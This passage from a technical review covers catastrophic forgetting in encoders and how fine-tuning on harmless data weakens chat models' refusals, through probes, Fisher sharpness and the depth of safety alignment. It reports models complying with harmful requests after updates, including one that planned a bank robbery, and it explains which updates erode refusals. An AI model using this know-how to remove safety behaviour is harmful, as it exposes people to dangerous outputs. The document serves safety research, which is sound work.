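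### Failed runs and the top layers

Fine-tuning the larger, 24-layer BERT on a small dataset was unreliable. With the same data and settings, one random seed could produce a good classifier while another produced a model that did no better than always choosing the most common answer. A popular explanation was that catastrophic forgetting caused the failed runs.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT*, compared three failed and three successful fine-tuning runs on RTE, a dataset of about 2,500 sentence pairs for which the model decides whether one sentence follows from the other. They put the pretrained weights back one layer at a time, starting from the top. Restoring about 10 of the 24 layers was often enough to bring back masked-word prediction. The successful runs had damage in the same layers, but much less of it.

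The failed runs had forgotten a good deal without learning anything. Their training loss stayed close to 0.69, the value a model gets by giving each of two answers a probability of one half, so new knowledge could not have displaced the old. The gradients had nearly vanished in the lower layers but remained large near the output, so training kept changing the top layers without benefit. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that the optimisation failure had caused the forgetting. To fix it, they used a small learning rate, applied a standard correction that shrinks the optimiser's earliest steps, and made 20 passes through the data instead of three. These changes raised average accuracy on RTE from 50.9% to 67.3% over 25 runs.

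The BERT runs suggest checking that a chat model has learned the new data in an update before blaming that data for lost behaviour. They also show that damage can be concentrated in a few layers and that restoring those layers can reverse it. But the severe damage occurred in runs that had visibly failed, whereas a chat model can lose a preference while its training loss falls as expected. The BERT runs give no reason to expect the damage behind such a lost preference to be in the same layers.

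A year earlier, Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2019), in *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?*, had also recommended a small learning rate. On 25,000 film reviews, a rate of 0.00002 worked well, while training at 0.0004 never converged. They described the problem as catastrophic forgetting, but they judged it from classification errors and did not test masked-word prediction, so they may well have been seeing the same optimisation failure. The advice holds either way, though it has a drawback for chat models, since Chen and colleagues found that a lower rate reduced forgetting but also worsened performance on the target task.

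### Keeping the old objective in the mix

Pruksachatkun, Phang and colleagues (2020), in *Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding*, tested whether training on one task helps or harms performance on the next. They trained RoBERTa-large on one of 11 intermediate tasks and then on one of 10 target tasks, running each of the 110 pairs three times. Without an intermediate task, the target scores averaged 78.2. Training first on a reading-comprehension task that requires common sense raised the average by 2.6 points. Training first on detecting duplicate Quora questions lowered it by 7.1, and a grammatical tagging task lowered it by 9.9.

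The researchers also ran 25 diagnostic tests on each intermediate model. Target scores tended to rise and fall with scores on tests of detecting altered sentences, such as those with two neighbouring words swapped or one word replaced. These tests are the most similar to masked-word prediction, and for two of them the correlation came almost entirely from the intermediate tasks that did harm. Pruksachatkun and colleagues conjectured that those tasks had made RoBERTa forget part of its pretraining. However, they did not measure masked-word loss, and some of the runs that followed the Quora task ended at chance level, so failed optimisation could explain part of the harm. The study shows that datasets with harmless content can differ widely in how much damage they do, but its ranking of tasks is unlikely to carry over to chat data.

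Phang, Calixto and colleagues (2020), in *English Intermediate-Task Training Improves Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer Too*, tried continuing to train on the pretraining objective as a remedy for forgetting. They trained XLM-R, an encoder pretrained on 100 languages, on intermediate tasks in English, which might have made it forget some of its other languages. In one version, they mixed in masked-word training on Wikipedia text in 40 languages. This did not consistently improve results over training on the English tasks alone.

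Training on the Quora task did the most harm when no masked-word training was mixed in, and adding it helped on every target task with separate results for classification and tagging. The drop in performance shrank from 4.4 points to 1.3 on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and from 6.5 to 2.4 on part-of-speech tagging. After SQuAD 1.1, which had done little harm, mixing in masked-word training made results on the same two tasks slightly worse. Replaying old data seems to have helped mainly where there was substantial damage to prevent. Phang and colleagues replayed pretraining text, though. An owner who wants to keep refusals would need to replay examples of refusals, and there is now evidence for that method from chat models.

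Owners often do not have the old data. *Recall and Learn* (2020), by Sanyuan Chen and colleagues, proposed a substitute called RecAdam, which adds a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights $\theta^*$:

$$L(\theta) = \lambda(t)\,L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \big(1-\lambda(t)\big)\,\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

The penalty approximates the pretraining loss near $\theta^*$, and $\gamma$ sets its strength. The coefficient $\lambda(t)$ rises from near 0 to near 1 during training, so training first keeps the model close to its old weights and later focuses on the task. The method scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. Because the penalty fades, it slows the model's drift from its old weights but doesn't permanently limit it. The penalty also treats every weight the same, whether or not a behaviour the owner values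 depends on that weight.

### Domain text before or after the labels

A sentence encoder turns a sentence into a vector, a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. Search engines use these vectors to find related text. BERT produces poor sentence vectors after pretraining alone, so developers usually train it further on pairs of sentences that people have labelled for similarity or for whether one follows from the other. This stage resembles preference training in that it uses human judgements to give a text predictor a general behaviour it lacked.

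A developer who also has unlabelled text from a specialist field can use it before the labelled stage or after it. Wang, Reimers and Gurevych (2021), in *TSDAE*, tried both orders with four ways of learning from the unlabelled text:

- **Masked-word prediction** is BERT's original objective.
- **TSDAE**, their own method, deletes 60% of a sentence's words, encodes the rest as one vector and trains the model to rebuild the sentence from it.
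- **Contrastive Tension (CT)** trains two copies of the encoder to give the same sentence similar vectors and different sentences dissimilar ones.
- **SimCSE** encodes each sentence twice with different parts of the network switched off at random, and trains the two vectors to match.

They tested the results on technical forum questions, duplicate questions from 12 other forums, paraphrased tweets and related scientific papers. The table gives the average scores, each over five random seeds.

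| Method for the domain text | Domain text only | Labels, then domain text | Domain text, then labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked-word prediction | 52.9 | 51.1 | 55.9 |
| TSDAE | 55.2 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| CT | 52.4 | 52.9 | 53.0 |
| SimCSE | 50.6 | 51.2 | 52.4 |

Every method had a better average score when training on domain text came first. Masked-word training after the labelled stage left the model worse than either kind of training alone. Compared with a similar model that had only the labelled stage, which scored 52.3, it lost about three points each on duplicate questions and tweets, barely changed on the technical forum and gained almost two points on scientific papers.

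The gap between the two orders was 4.8 points for masked-word prediction but only 0.1 for CT, which did better with the labels first on three of the four tasks. This is probably because CT, much like the labelled stage, directly trains the similarity of sentence vectors. Masked-word loss doesn't depend on whole-sentence vectors, so they can deteriorate without affecting it. That makes the drop forgetting rather than objective undoing, since unlabelled sentences contain no similarity judgements that could contradict the labels.

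The tests also favour whichever order puts the labelled stage last, because they measure what that stage teaches. The labelled stage may well have erased some knowledge of the field, but if so, the loss lowered scores by less than the training raised them. A chat model's owner is in a similar position, since users see the replies and not the next-token loss. The result therefore suggests doing preference training after training on documents. How well that works for chat models has to be tested separately, and even the largest gap here, 4.8 points, can't be used to estimate how many refusals would be lost.

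Sun and colleagues had earlier recommended the same order as Wang and colleagues, with further pretraining on domain text before the labelled task. In their experiments, the extra pretraining cut the error rate on film reviews from about 5.4% to 4.4%, but they did not test the reverse order.

### The cost of repeating the labelled stage

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AdaSent*, repeated the comparison on 17 classification tasks, with only eight labelled examples per class for the final classifier. Training on domain text before the labelled stage again worked better than training on it afterwards, for all three methods they tried. Training on it afterwards made the sentence encoder worse than using no domain text at all. They suggest that the later training distorts the arrangement of vectors that the labelled stage produced.

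The better order requires a developer to repeat the labelled stage for every specialist field, even though that stage uses only general sentence pairs. For the 15 tasks tested, each run took 0.27 hours on one graphics processor. With all the labelled data considered, each run would have taken about four hours, or 60 hours in total.

Their remedy is to store the effect of the labelled stage in an adapter, a small set of extra weights inserted into the network. The developer freezes the original encoder and trains the adapter once on the labelled pairs, then trains a separate copy of the encoder on text from each field and inserts the same adapter into every copy. With 1,000 steps of domain training per task, total training time for 15 tasks fell from 8.47 hours to 4.59.

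| Training | 11 general tasks | 6 specialist tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 70.0 | 63.3 |
| Domain text, then labels | 72.7 | 67.6 |
| Domain text, plus the shared adapter | 73.4 | 68.0 |
| Labels, then domain text in an adapter | 70.1 | 64.6 |

The shared adapter did at least as well as repeating the labelled stage, which is surprising because it had not been trained to work with the altered weights. In the last row, the tuned encoder stayed frozen and only an adapter learned from the domain text. On the general tasks, this was hardly better than using no domain text, which suggests that the order of training still matters when a small add-on is used. Huang and colleagues also tried LoRA and two other kinds of add-on in this role, and none matched the shared adapter.

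The adapter can be reused only if each copy keeps the original vocabulary, and each copy's domain training should use the same objective as the pretraining. When the researchers replaced masked-word prediction with TSDAE, accuracy with the shared adapter fell from 69.7% to 67.3%. Repeating the labelled stage limited the fall to 0.6 points. For chat models, the closest equivalent is to update the base model and then add back the weight difference that chat training produced. AdaSent makes this plausible, but its adapter only had to encode sentence similarity, so its success does not establish that refusals would survive the same transfer.

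### LoRA on a sequence of tasks

LoRA, itself a kind of add-on, appears to almost eliminate forgetting in BERT. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, Pandey (2026) trained BERT-base on four tasks in turn: RTE, recognising paraphrases, judging grammar and classifying the sentiment of film reviews. Pandey measured forgetting as the average fall in accuracy on the first three tasks from the level reached just after training on each. Over five runs, forgetting was 19.9 percentage points when all the weights were trainable and 0.6 with LoRA.

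LoRA's final accuracy was nevertheless lower, at 59.5% against 64.5% for full fine-tuning. Adding back the accuracy each method lost puts the average just after training at about 79% for full fine-tuning and 60% for LoRA. Always choosing the most common answer on the standard test sets for these four tasks would also score about 60%. Pandey used the same learning rate for both methods, although LoRA usually needs a higher one, so the LoRA models may have forgotten little because they had not learned much in the first place.

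A longer run with six tasks supports this reading. Average forgetting with LoRA rose to 5.6 points, and accuracy at detecting paraphrases fell by about 36 points. About 68% of the pairs in that test set are paraphrases, so a model that switched from always answering "yes" to always answering "no" would show almost the same drop, from about 68% to 32%.

Pandey attributes LoRA's advantage to the frozen weights. Training only the classifier on top of a frozen BERT gave similarly low forgetting, 3.1 points, whereas training the top layer as well gave 13.2. This explanation is reasonable, but a frozen model can also learn less. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to a weight according to how much earlier tasks depended on it, led to 15.5 points of forgetting but the highest final accuracy of the three methods, 67.0%, though on different random seeds.

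These results don't support relying on LoRA to protect a chat model, since the Llama model that began to plan a bank robbery had also been trained with LoRA. The BERT result is better evidence that a low forgetting score means little unless it is reported with accuracy on the new task.

### Why encoder results transfer only in part

An encoder that classifies text usually gets a new output layer, called a task head, for each task, which replaces the word-prediction layer. The developer rarely needs the old layer again. Mosbach and colleagues remark that there is no clear reason to preserve masked-word prediction after fine-tuning, unless another stage of training follows. A chat model, however, uses one output layer for everything, so an update that changes the probability of a word in a company's reports can directly change the probability of the same word at the start of a refusal. The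 model's owner also needs the old behaviour to keep working.

The models also differ in size. BERT-base has about 110 million weights, and a chat model with 8 billion is more than 70 times larger. Having more weights might let a model learn new behaviour while losing less of the old. But Ji and colleagues found that safety training reversed more steeply in larger models, at least at first. The encoder experiments cover too narrow a range of sizes to show which effect is stronger.

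Refusing dangerous requests is also a broader behaviour than classification. A paraphrase classifier chooses from a small set of labels and is tested on data that resembles its training data. To refuse dangerous requests, a chat model has to recognise them across topics and phrasings that no dataset covers, and then write a suitable reply. Its refusals could fail on one kind of request while its average accuracy on a fixed test held steady. Sentence encoders come somewhat closer to this breadth because their similarity scores have to work for any sentence, which is one more reason to give the order-of-training result more weight than the classification results.

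These experiments provide little evidence about objective undoing, because raw text from a specialist field cannot contradict a sentence encoder's labels the way new replies can contradict a chat model's learned preferences.

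## What ordinary fine-tuning does to refusals, and whether they are erased

It became widely known in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass through the harmless Alpaca dataset. They sent each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5. The share with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. They named catastrophic forgetting and a tension between being helpful and being harmless as possible causes but tested neither. Both models are now obsolete, but newer ones lose refusals in the same way.

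If a model refuses less often after fine-tuning, it may no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, which would mean that training has erased something the refusals depended on. Or it may still distinguish them but refuse less anyway, which would mean that training has bypassed the distinction. The model's owner would have to teach the distinction again in the first case, but only reconnect it to refusing in the second. Catastrophic forgetting and objective undoing could each lead to either case, since those terms describe why a behaviour was lost, not what remains of it inside the model.

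### Which updates weakened refusals

To tell the two possibilities apart, Cao and colleagues made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights. They trained each model with LoRA on five harmless datasets, three times per dataset with different random seeds, which gave 120 versions. The other 18 came from training all the weights of two of the models. Three datasets are instruction-style, with varied requests and answers (Alpaca, Dolly and the programming dataset Code-Alpaca). The other two are task-style (GSM8K, with school mathematics problems, and MedQA, with medical exam questions).

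The table gives harmful compliance in per cent, as a range over datasets and seeds.

| Model | Before | After instruction-style data | After task-style data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 | 34.0–59.0 | 0.3–1.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 23.3–33.7 | 1.4–3.8 |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3 | 46.2–91.7 | 21.9–28.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3 | 9.7–23.6 | 1.7–5.9 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0 | 6.9–47.6 | 0.3–35.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4 | 10.1–35.8 | 0.7–1.7 |
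| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7 | 11.1–21.9 | 0.3–2.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1 | 13.2–21.9 | 0.3–1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights trained | 0.7 | 53.5–84.4 | – |
| Qwen3-8B, all weights trained | 3.1 | 40.6–70.8 | – |

Cao and colleagues counted refusals as weakened if harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points, which happened in 84 of the 138 versions. Instruction-style data caused most of the weakening. Excluding Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its weights for each token, there were 21 LoRA versions per dataset across seven models. Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21, Dolly in 18 and Code-Alpaca in 15. Task-style data left refusals almost unchanged, except that GSM8K raised OLMo's harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points. MedQA had no such effect on OLMo.

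Training all the weights weakened refusals in every case, and did so more than LoRA on the same data. Three runs of Qwen3-14B on Code-Alpaca that differed only in their random seed ended with harmful compliance rates of 10%, 13% and 36%. Repeating an update on the same data may therefore not give an equally safe model.

### Inside the fine-tuned models

As a chat model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on hidden states. Cao and colleagues trained probes on each aligned checkpoint to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, using one probe per layer at each of two tokens. One was the last token of the user's request, where the model has processed the whole request. The other was the last token of the chat template, the fixed text that marks the start of the model's turn, where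 the model computes the first word of its answer.

They then froze the probes and applied them to the fine-tuned models. A probe trained afresh on each new model could find the information even if fine-tuning had rearranged it. A frozen probe tests whether it is still there in the form the aligned checkpoint used. To measure this, they took the gap between the probe's average scores for the two kinds of request, relative to the spread of the scores:

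$$d' = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{s}_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma_{\text{pooled}}}, \qquad \text{retention} = \frac{d'_{\text{fine-tuned}}}{d'_{\text{aligned}}}$$

A retention of 1 means that the frozen probe separates the requests as well as it did before the update.

At the request's last token, retention was between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 versions, including the Ministral model that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the template's last token, median retention was 0.87 in versions whose refusals had held up and 0.38 in versions whose refusals had weakened. Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, while harmless requests had stayed in place. The probe still scored a harmful request above a harmless one at least 98% of the time, but with the cut-off that had worked on the aligned checkpoint, it missed a median of 39% of the harmful requests.

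The drift at this token closely followed the change in behaviour. Across all the versions, the rank correlation between retention and the rise in harmful compliance was −0.87. The same held for individual requests. On a scale where the aligned checkpoint's average harmless request is 0 and its average harmful one is 1, the request about robbing a bank fell from 1.02 to 0.52 after Llama was trained on Alpaca, but only to 1.01 after GSM8K. Harmful requests that a weakened model fulfilled were typically at 0.39, and those it still refused were at 0.62. Measured at the end of the request itself, the ones it fulfilled were still at 0.95.

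Cao and colleagues also tested one LoRA run per model and dataset partway through training. In the runs that ended with weakened refusals, retention at the template's last token had dropped to 0.50 after 25 of the 200 steps, close to its final 0.45. By then, harmful compliance had risen by 9 points, out of an eventual 22. Most of the internal change came before most of the change in behaviour, as one would expect if the internal change contributed to the change in behaviour.

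### What the probes can and cannot prove

A probe shows that a simple classifier can read some information from a model's hidden states, but not that the model uses that information. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either token. They ran several checks on the probes, and the table gives median retention for each.

| Probe | End of request, refusals weakened | End of request, refusals kept | End of template, refusals weakened | End of template, refusals kept |
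|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen linear probe | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Linear probe retrained on each new model | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Frozen nonlinear probe | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Frozen linear probe, requests from new sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Frozen linear probe for the request's length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

Retraining the probe recovered part of the loss at the end of the template, so fine-tuning had evidently rearranged some of the information there and weakened the rest.

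Cao and colleagues took their harmful and harmless requests from different datasets, so a probe could partly rely on differences in style. On requests from datasets it had not seen, the probe was less accurate even in the aligned checkpoints. In the models with weakened refusals, retention on these requests was 0.84 at the end of the request. The distinction between harmful and harmless requests may have weakened somewhat at that position, though far less than at the end of the template.

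Retention at the end of the template also fell for the length probe, which has nothing to do with harm. Any fine-tuning on answers changes the model's activations at this token, because the model computes its first word there. The harm probe at this token also reacts to more than harm. In the aligned checkpoints, it flagged 47–83% of a set of harmless requests written to look harmful, which chat models often refuse. The probe at the end of the request flagged only 1–6% of them. The harm probe's reading at the end of the template is therefore close to a measure of how likely the model is to refuse. It is unsurprising that this reading falls when the model refuses less, and the fall shows where the model changed without explaining why.

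Cao and colleagues also cite evidence that probes can separate harmful from harmless requests in base models, before any preference training. A model could therefore keep this distinction even if an update removed everything it had learned from preference training. The probes make it very unlikely that these 138 models lost their refusals because they stopped recognising harmful requests. But a probe at the end of the request cannot show what happened to the learned connection between recognising a harmful request and refusing it.

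### Sensitivity near the output

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, studied that connection, which they call routing. In their account, preference training directs the internal representation of a harmful request towards a refusal, and fine-tuning disturbs this route while leaving the representation in place. Their main evidence is a measure called Fisher information, which describes how sensitive a model's output is to small changes in its weights. For a small change $\Delta\theta$,

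$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\theta}\,\|\,\pi_{\theta+\Delta\theta}\big) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F(\theta)\,\Delta\theta$$

where $F(\theta)$ is the Fisher matrix. Its largest eigenvalue gives the sensitivity in the most sensitive direction, which Guo and colleagues call sharpness. They estimated the matrix separately for each part of the network, using 100 harmful requests $x_i$ with refusals $y_i$:

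$$\hat{F}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i g_i g_i^{\top}, \qquad g_i = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The sensitivity of refusals was concentrated in a few directions. The most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the total over the top 64, compared with 27% for answers to science questions. Safety training reduced sharpness roughly a hundredfold in most layers. Subsequent fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples reduced it further in the middle layers but increased it 11.2-fold in the last layer. In a model trained to answer science questions, the corresponding increase for those questions was 1.2-fold.

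The same fine-tuning changed behaviour drastically. Guo and colleagues used three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: the released model, one trained on 256 additional safety examples, and one trained on about 10,000. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer. Guo and colleagues call this the attack success rate, although the fine-tuning data was harmless.

| Version | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, all weights | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
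|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 71.2 | 44.8 |
| With 256 safety examples | 0 | 85.7 | 24.5 | 74.8 | 58.8 |
| With 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 67.6 | 31.2 |

The 85.7% is an extreme case, from training all the weights at two and a half times the learning rate Cao and colleagues used for full-weight runs. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, also fell from 66% to 52%, and after 5,000 examples it was 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Because the model lost more than its refusals, this is weaker evidence for selective damage than the comparison of sharpness suggests. With LoRA, MMLU scores barely changed, and 100 examples weakened refusals much less or not at all.

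The weaker refusals may also have caused the rise in sharpness, rather than the reverse. The estimate uses the gradient of the log-probability of a fixed refusal, and that gradient grows as the refusal becomes less likely. For a single choice between refusing and complying, the squared gradient with respect to the log-odds is $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability of refusing. A fall in $p$ from 99% to 96.7% multiplies it by 11. Safety training would likewise lower the measured sharpness just by making refusals more probable. However, this does not explain why sharpness increased only in the last layers.

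Timing is a further difficulty. In the first formula above, the damage from a small update is determined by the sensitivity at its starting point, the aligned checkpoint, which Guo and colleagues found to be low. High sharpness after the update could make the next one more dangerous, but it cannot explain the loss that has already occurred.

They looked for more direct evidence in the hidden states. First they applied the model's final output step to the hidden state after each layer, to see which opening words it favoured at that depth. In the fine-tuned model, refusal words still gained support through the later layers, but compliance words gained more. Then they used activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one model into another while both process the same prompt. Copying the final layer's state from the aligned checkpoint into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the aligned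 checkpoint's preference for refusal words.

That figure is weak evidence of where the change occurred. The final hidden state almost completely determines the first word, so copying it would restore the preference wherever in the network the change had begun. But copying the state from earlier layers restored less, which means the fine-tuned model's later layers contributed to the change.

Cao and colleagues, by contrast, found the change at the end of the template well before the last layer. In five of their eight models it was visible by half the network's depth, whereas the damage in BERT was in the top layers. Their LoRA runs trained only the attention matrices, which move information between tokens, but Guo and colleagues located the sharpening in the component that processes each token separately. Refusals can therefore weaken without any change to that component's weights. Both groups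 still conclude that the model represents the request as harmful and that something later in the computation stops this from producing a refusal.

### Conflicting gradients and opening words

Before Guo and colleagues' work, a common explanation was gradient conflict, in which a training step that fits the new data better also moves the weights in a direction that weakens refusals. If a few conflicting examples caused most of the weakening, removing them should protect the model. Guo and colleagues used each of two published rankings to select 100 Alpaca examples with little conflict, and compared training on them with training on 100 random examples. For the version of Llama with 256 safety examples, the share of unsafe answers was 83% with random examples, 54% with one ranking and 62% with the other. For the version with 10,000, it was 63% with random examples, and one ranking lowered it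 to 55% while the other raised it to 71%.

Conflict therefore seems to affect how much refusals weaken, sometimes considerably, but refusals still collapsed without the examples that conflicted most. This counts against a handful of unusual examples being responsible. A milder conflict spread across the whole dataset could still be responsible, because even the examples with the least conflict may have had some.

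Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) offered another explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They argued that safety training mainly changes a reply's first few tokens. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to their harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The KL divergence between chat models and their base models, measured along the text of harmful answers, was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. A refusal opening was also nearly enough to make a base model safe. Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its reply had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot".

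They suggest that this makes refusals easy to disturb by accident. Preference training also makes a chat model confident about how to start a helpful reply, for instance with "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but many fine-tuning datasets start directly with the answer. This mismatch produces large gradients at the first tokens, much like the confident conflicts that *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* describes, and those gradients may also change how the model opens a refusal.

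The speed at which refusals are lost fits this idea. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on summaries of conversations, the rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.1% within ten steps, but was only 25.5% after more than 600. When they used a dataset of database queries, the rate was 13.6% after ten steps and 14.9% at the end.

Their direct test is less convincing for harmless data. When they restricted how far training could shift the probabilities of the first five tokens, the rate after training on the summaries was 3.2% instead of 23.4%. But they had also raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, which alone gave 3.8%, while the restriction alone gave 23.1%. On the database queries, either measure alone was enough. The results on the summaries are therefore good evidence that the first training steps cause the damage, but little evidence that the first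 tokens of the reply are responsible.

A separate experiment supports their account better. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further to return to a refusal after a reply had begun badly, which extended the effect of its safety training deeper into the reply. After training on the summaries, this model gave harmful answers to 2.1% of requests. The improvement may be due to the added depth or to the 256 additional safety examples. Depth also depends on the training recipe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that a version of DPO that trains in stages suppressed the tokens between the 20th and 100th positions of unsafe replies 2.7 times as strongly as ordinary DPO.

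The opening-words account explains the differences between datasets less well. GSM8K solutions also start without a friendly phrase, yet training on them left refusals nearly intact in Llama-2-7B-Chat and in most of the models that Cao and colleagues tested. The similarity of the training prompts to harmful requests may matter more. Many harmful requests have the same form as an Alpaca prompt, such as "provide a list of" something, whereas a school mathematics problem looks quite different. This is a conjecture, and it does not explain why GSM8K weakened OLMo's refusals.

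The explanations are partly compatible. New data could conflict with the model's habits mainly over the opening words of a reply, and refusals could be unusually sensitive to the resulting change in weights. The evidence for this conflict is stronger than the evidence that sharpness in the last layer causes the loss of refusals. No published experiment has separated the effect of the prompt's form from that of the answer's opening across the datasets and models that Cao and colleagues used.

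### How much survives, and for how long

The idea that fine-tuning redirects abilities more than it deletes them predates these studies of refusals. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan argued for it in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024). Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, cite that paper for the finding that a different prompt can bring back abilities a model seemed to have lost. *HyperRepair* (2026) groups the paper with other work suggesting that some declines reflect how a model accesses and applies knowledge it still has.

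Another test is how quickly a model relearns what it lost. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) used fine-tuning to remove a model's ability to predict stories with a plot twist. When the researchers retrained the model on such stories, it needed fewer examples and reached a lower loss than a control model that had never seen them. The comparison shows how much of the speed comes from having had the ability before.

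Refusals also return quickly. Guo and colleagues found that 10 safety examples brought unsafe answers back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Scores on general tests mostly held steady, although accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell by 11 points for one version of Llama and 13 for one version of Qwen2.5-7B. Those tests don't measure whether the repaired models had also started refusing harmless requests. The study also had no control model that had never learned to refuse, so refusals may return quickly partly because refusing is easy to learn. Huang, Chen and Dong saw faster relearning after more safety training, which is some evidence that the earlier training also contributes.

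Guo and colleagues give a second argument that the route to refusal survives fine-tuning. When they made a fine-tuned model begin its reply with a refusal phrase, unsafe answers fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with 256 safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the one with 10,000. They reason that a fixed phrase adds no knowledge about safety, so the model must still have had that knowledge. But the base model that Qi and colleagues tested, which had no safety training, responded to such a phrase just as strongly. Models learn in pretraining to continue a refusal once it has begun. The result shows that the fine-tuned models kept this ability, but it does not show that they kept a learned tendency to refuse.

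Palit and colleagues show how an update can hide something without deleting it. They taught a small network a set of facts, representing the subject of each fact $i$ by a vector

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

in which $\mu$ is common to all the facts and $e_i$ is specific to one. When the network learns new facts, the hidden states of all the old ones move in a common direction, at a speed proportional to $\alpha$. The shift favours the new answers and hides many of the old ones, but it leaves the differences between the old facts mostly intact. In both this network and a language model trained on invented biographies, recall of the old facts collapsed and then partly recovered as training on the new facts continued. Smaller changes specific to each fact kept accumulating, and later caused a slow decline that did not reverse.

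The caution in the earlier small model weakened in a similar way, because risky and ordinary prompts shared the weight $w_2$. But a single shift common to all prompts cannot fully explain what happens to real refusals, because Cao and colleagues found that, at the end of the template, harmful requests moved along the probe's scale while harmless ones did not. Refusals also did not recover by themselves during the 200 steps.

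Even if an update at first only bypasses a behaviour, longer training may erase what the behaviour depends on. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of the grammar's rules. The models soon stopped producing sequences that used the other half, but they lost the ability to interpret those rules in a prompt only after orders of magnitude more training.

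The two losses depended differently on the learning rate $\eta$. The optimiser, Adam, changes each weight by roughly $\eta$ per step. After $t$ steps, a weight has moved about $\eta t$ if the steps all push in the same direction, but only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$ if they push in random directions. The time needed to move a given distance is therefore proportional to $1/\eta$ in the first case and $1/\eta^2$ in the second. The time before the models stopped using the rules scaled as $1/\eta$, and the time before they lost the ability to interpret them scaled as $1/\eta^2$, which suggests that the slower loss came from random drift. Halving the learning rate would then double the time before behaviour changes but quadruple the time before the underlying representations change.

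Luo and colleagues saw a similar separation in a model pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. Within 100 steps, it no longer wrote French well. The model recovered immediately if they reintroduced French at that stage, but it relearned the language much less well if they waited until its internal representation of French had begun to deteriorate. These were small models losing an ability learned in pretraining, so the number of steps does not carry over to refusals in a chat model.

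The general pattern is still a reason for caution about long updates. Cao and colleagues trained for only 200 steps, and Guo and colleagues restored refusals with 50 safety examples after runs of up to about 1,250 steps. Continued pretraining on a large document collection can run for far longer, and neither study shows whether a chat model would still distinguish harmful requests afterwards.

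## Why training on a model's own outputs forgets less

Nearly all the updates described so far used off-policy text, such as Alpaca's answers, a company's documents or summaries of conversations. In on-policy training, the model learns from replies it has just written. Several research groups have found that models lose much less of their earlier behaviour this way.

The formula for the optimum explains why training on a model's own outputs causes less objective undoing. In the earlier worked example, a model gave the preferred reply 93% of the time, and training on text that contained it 20% of the time lowered the rate to 20%. Suppose the owner had instead used reinforcement learning with a reward for factual accuracy, and both replies were equally accurate. The optimal distribution $\pi^*$ multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so the rate stays at 93%. The preference weakens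 only if the reward favours the other reply. This argument doesn't cover catastrophic forgetting, which happens on prompts outside the training and has to be studied by experiment.

### What the two directions of KL divergence predict

SFT lowers the forward KL, from the training text's distribution to the model, while reinforcement learning with a KL penalty lowers the reverse KL, from the model to $\pi^*$.

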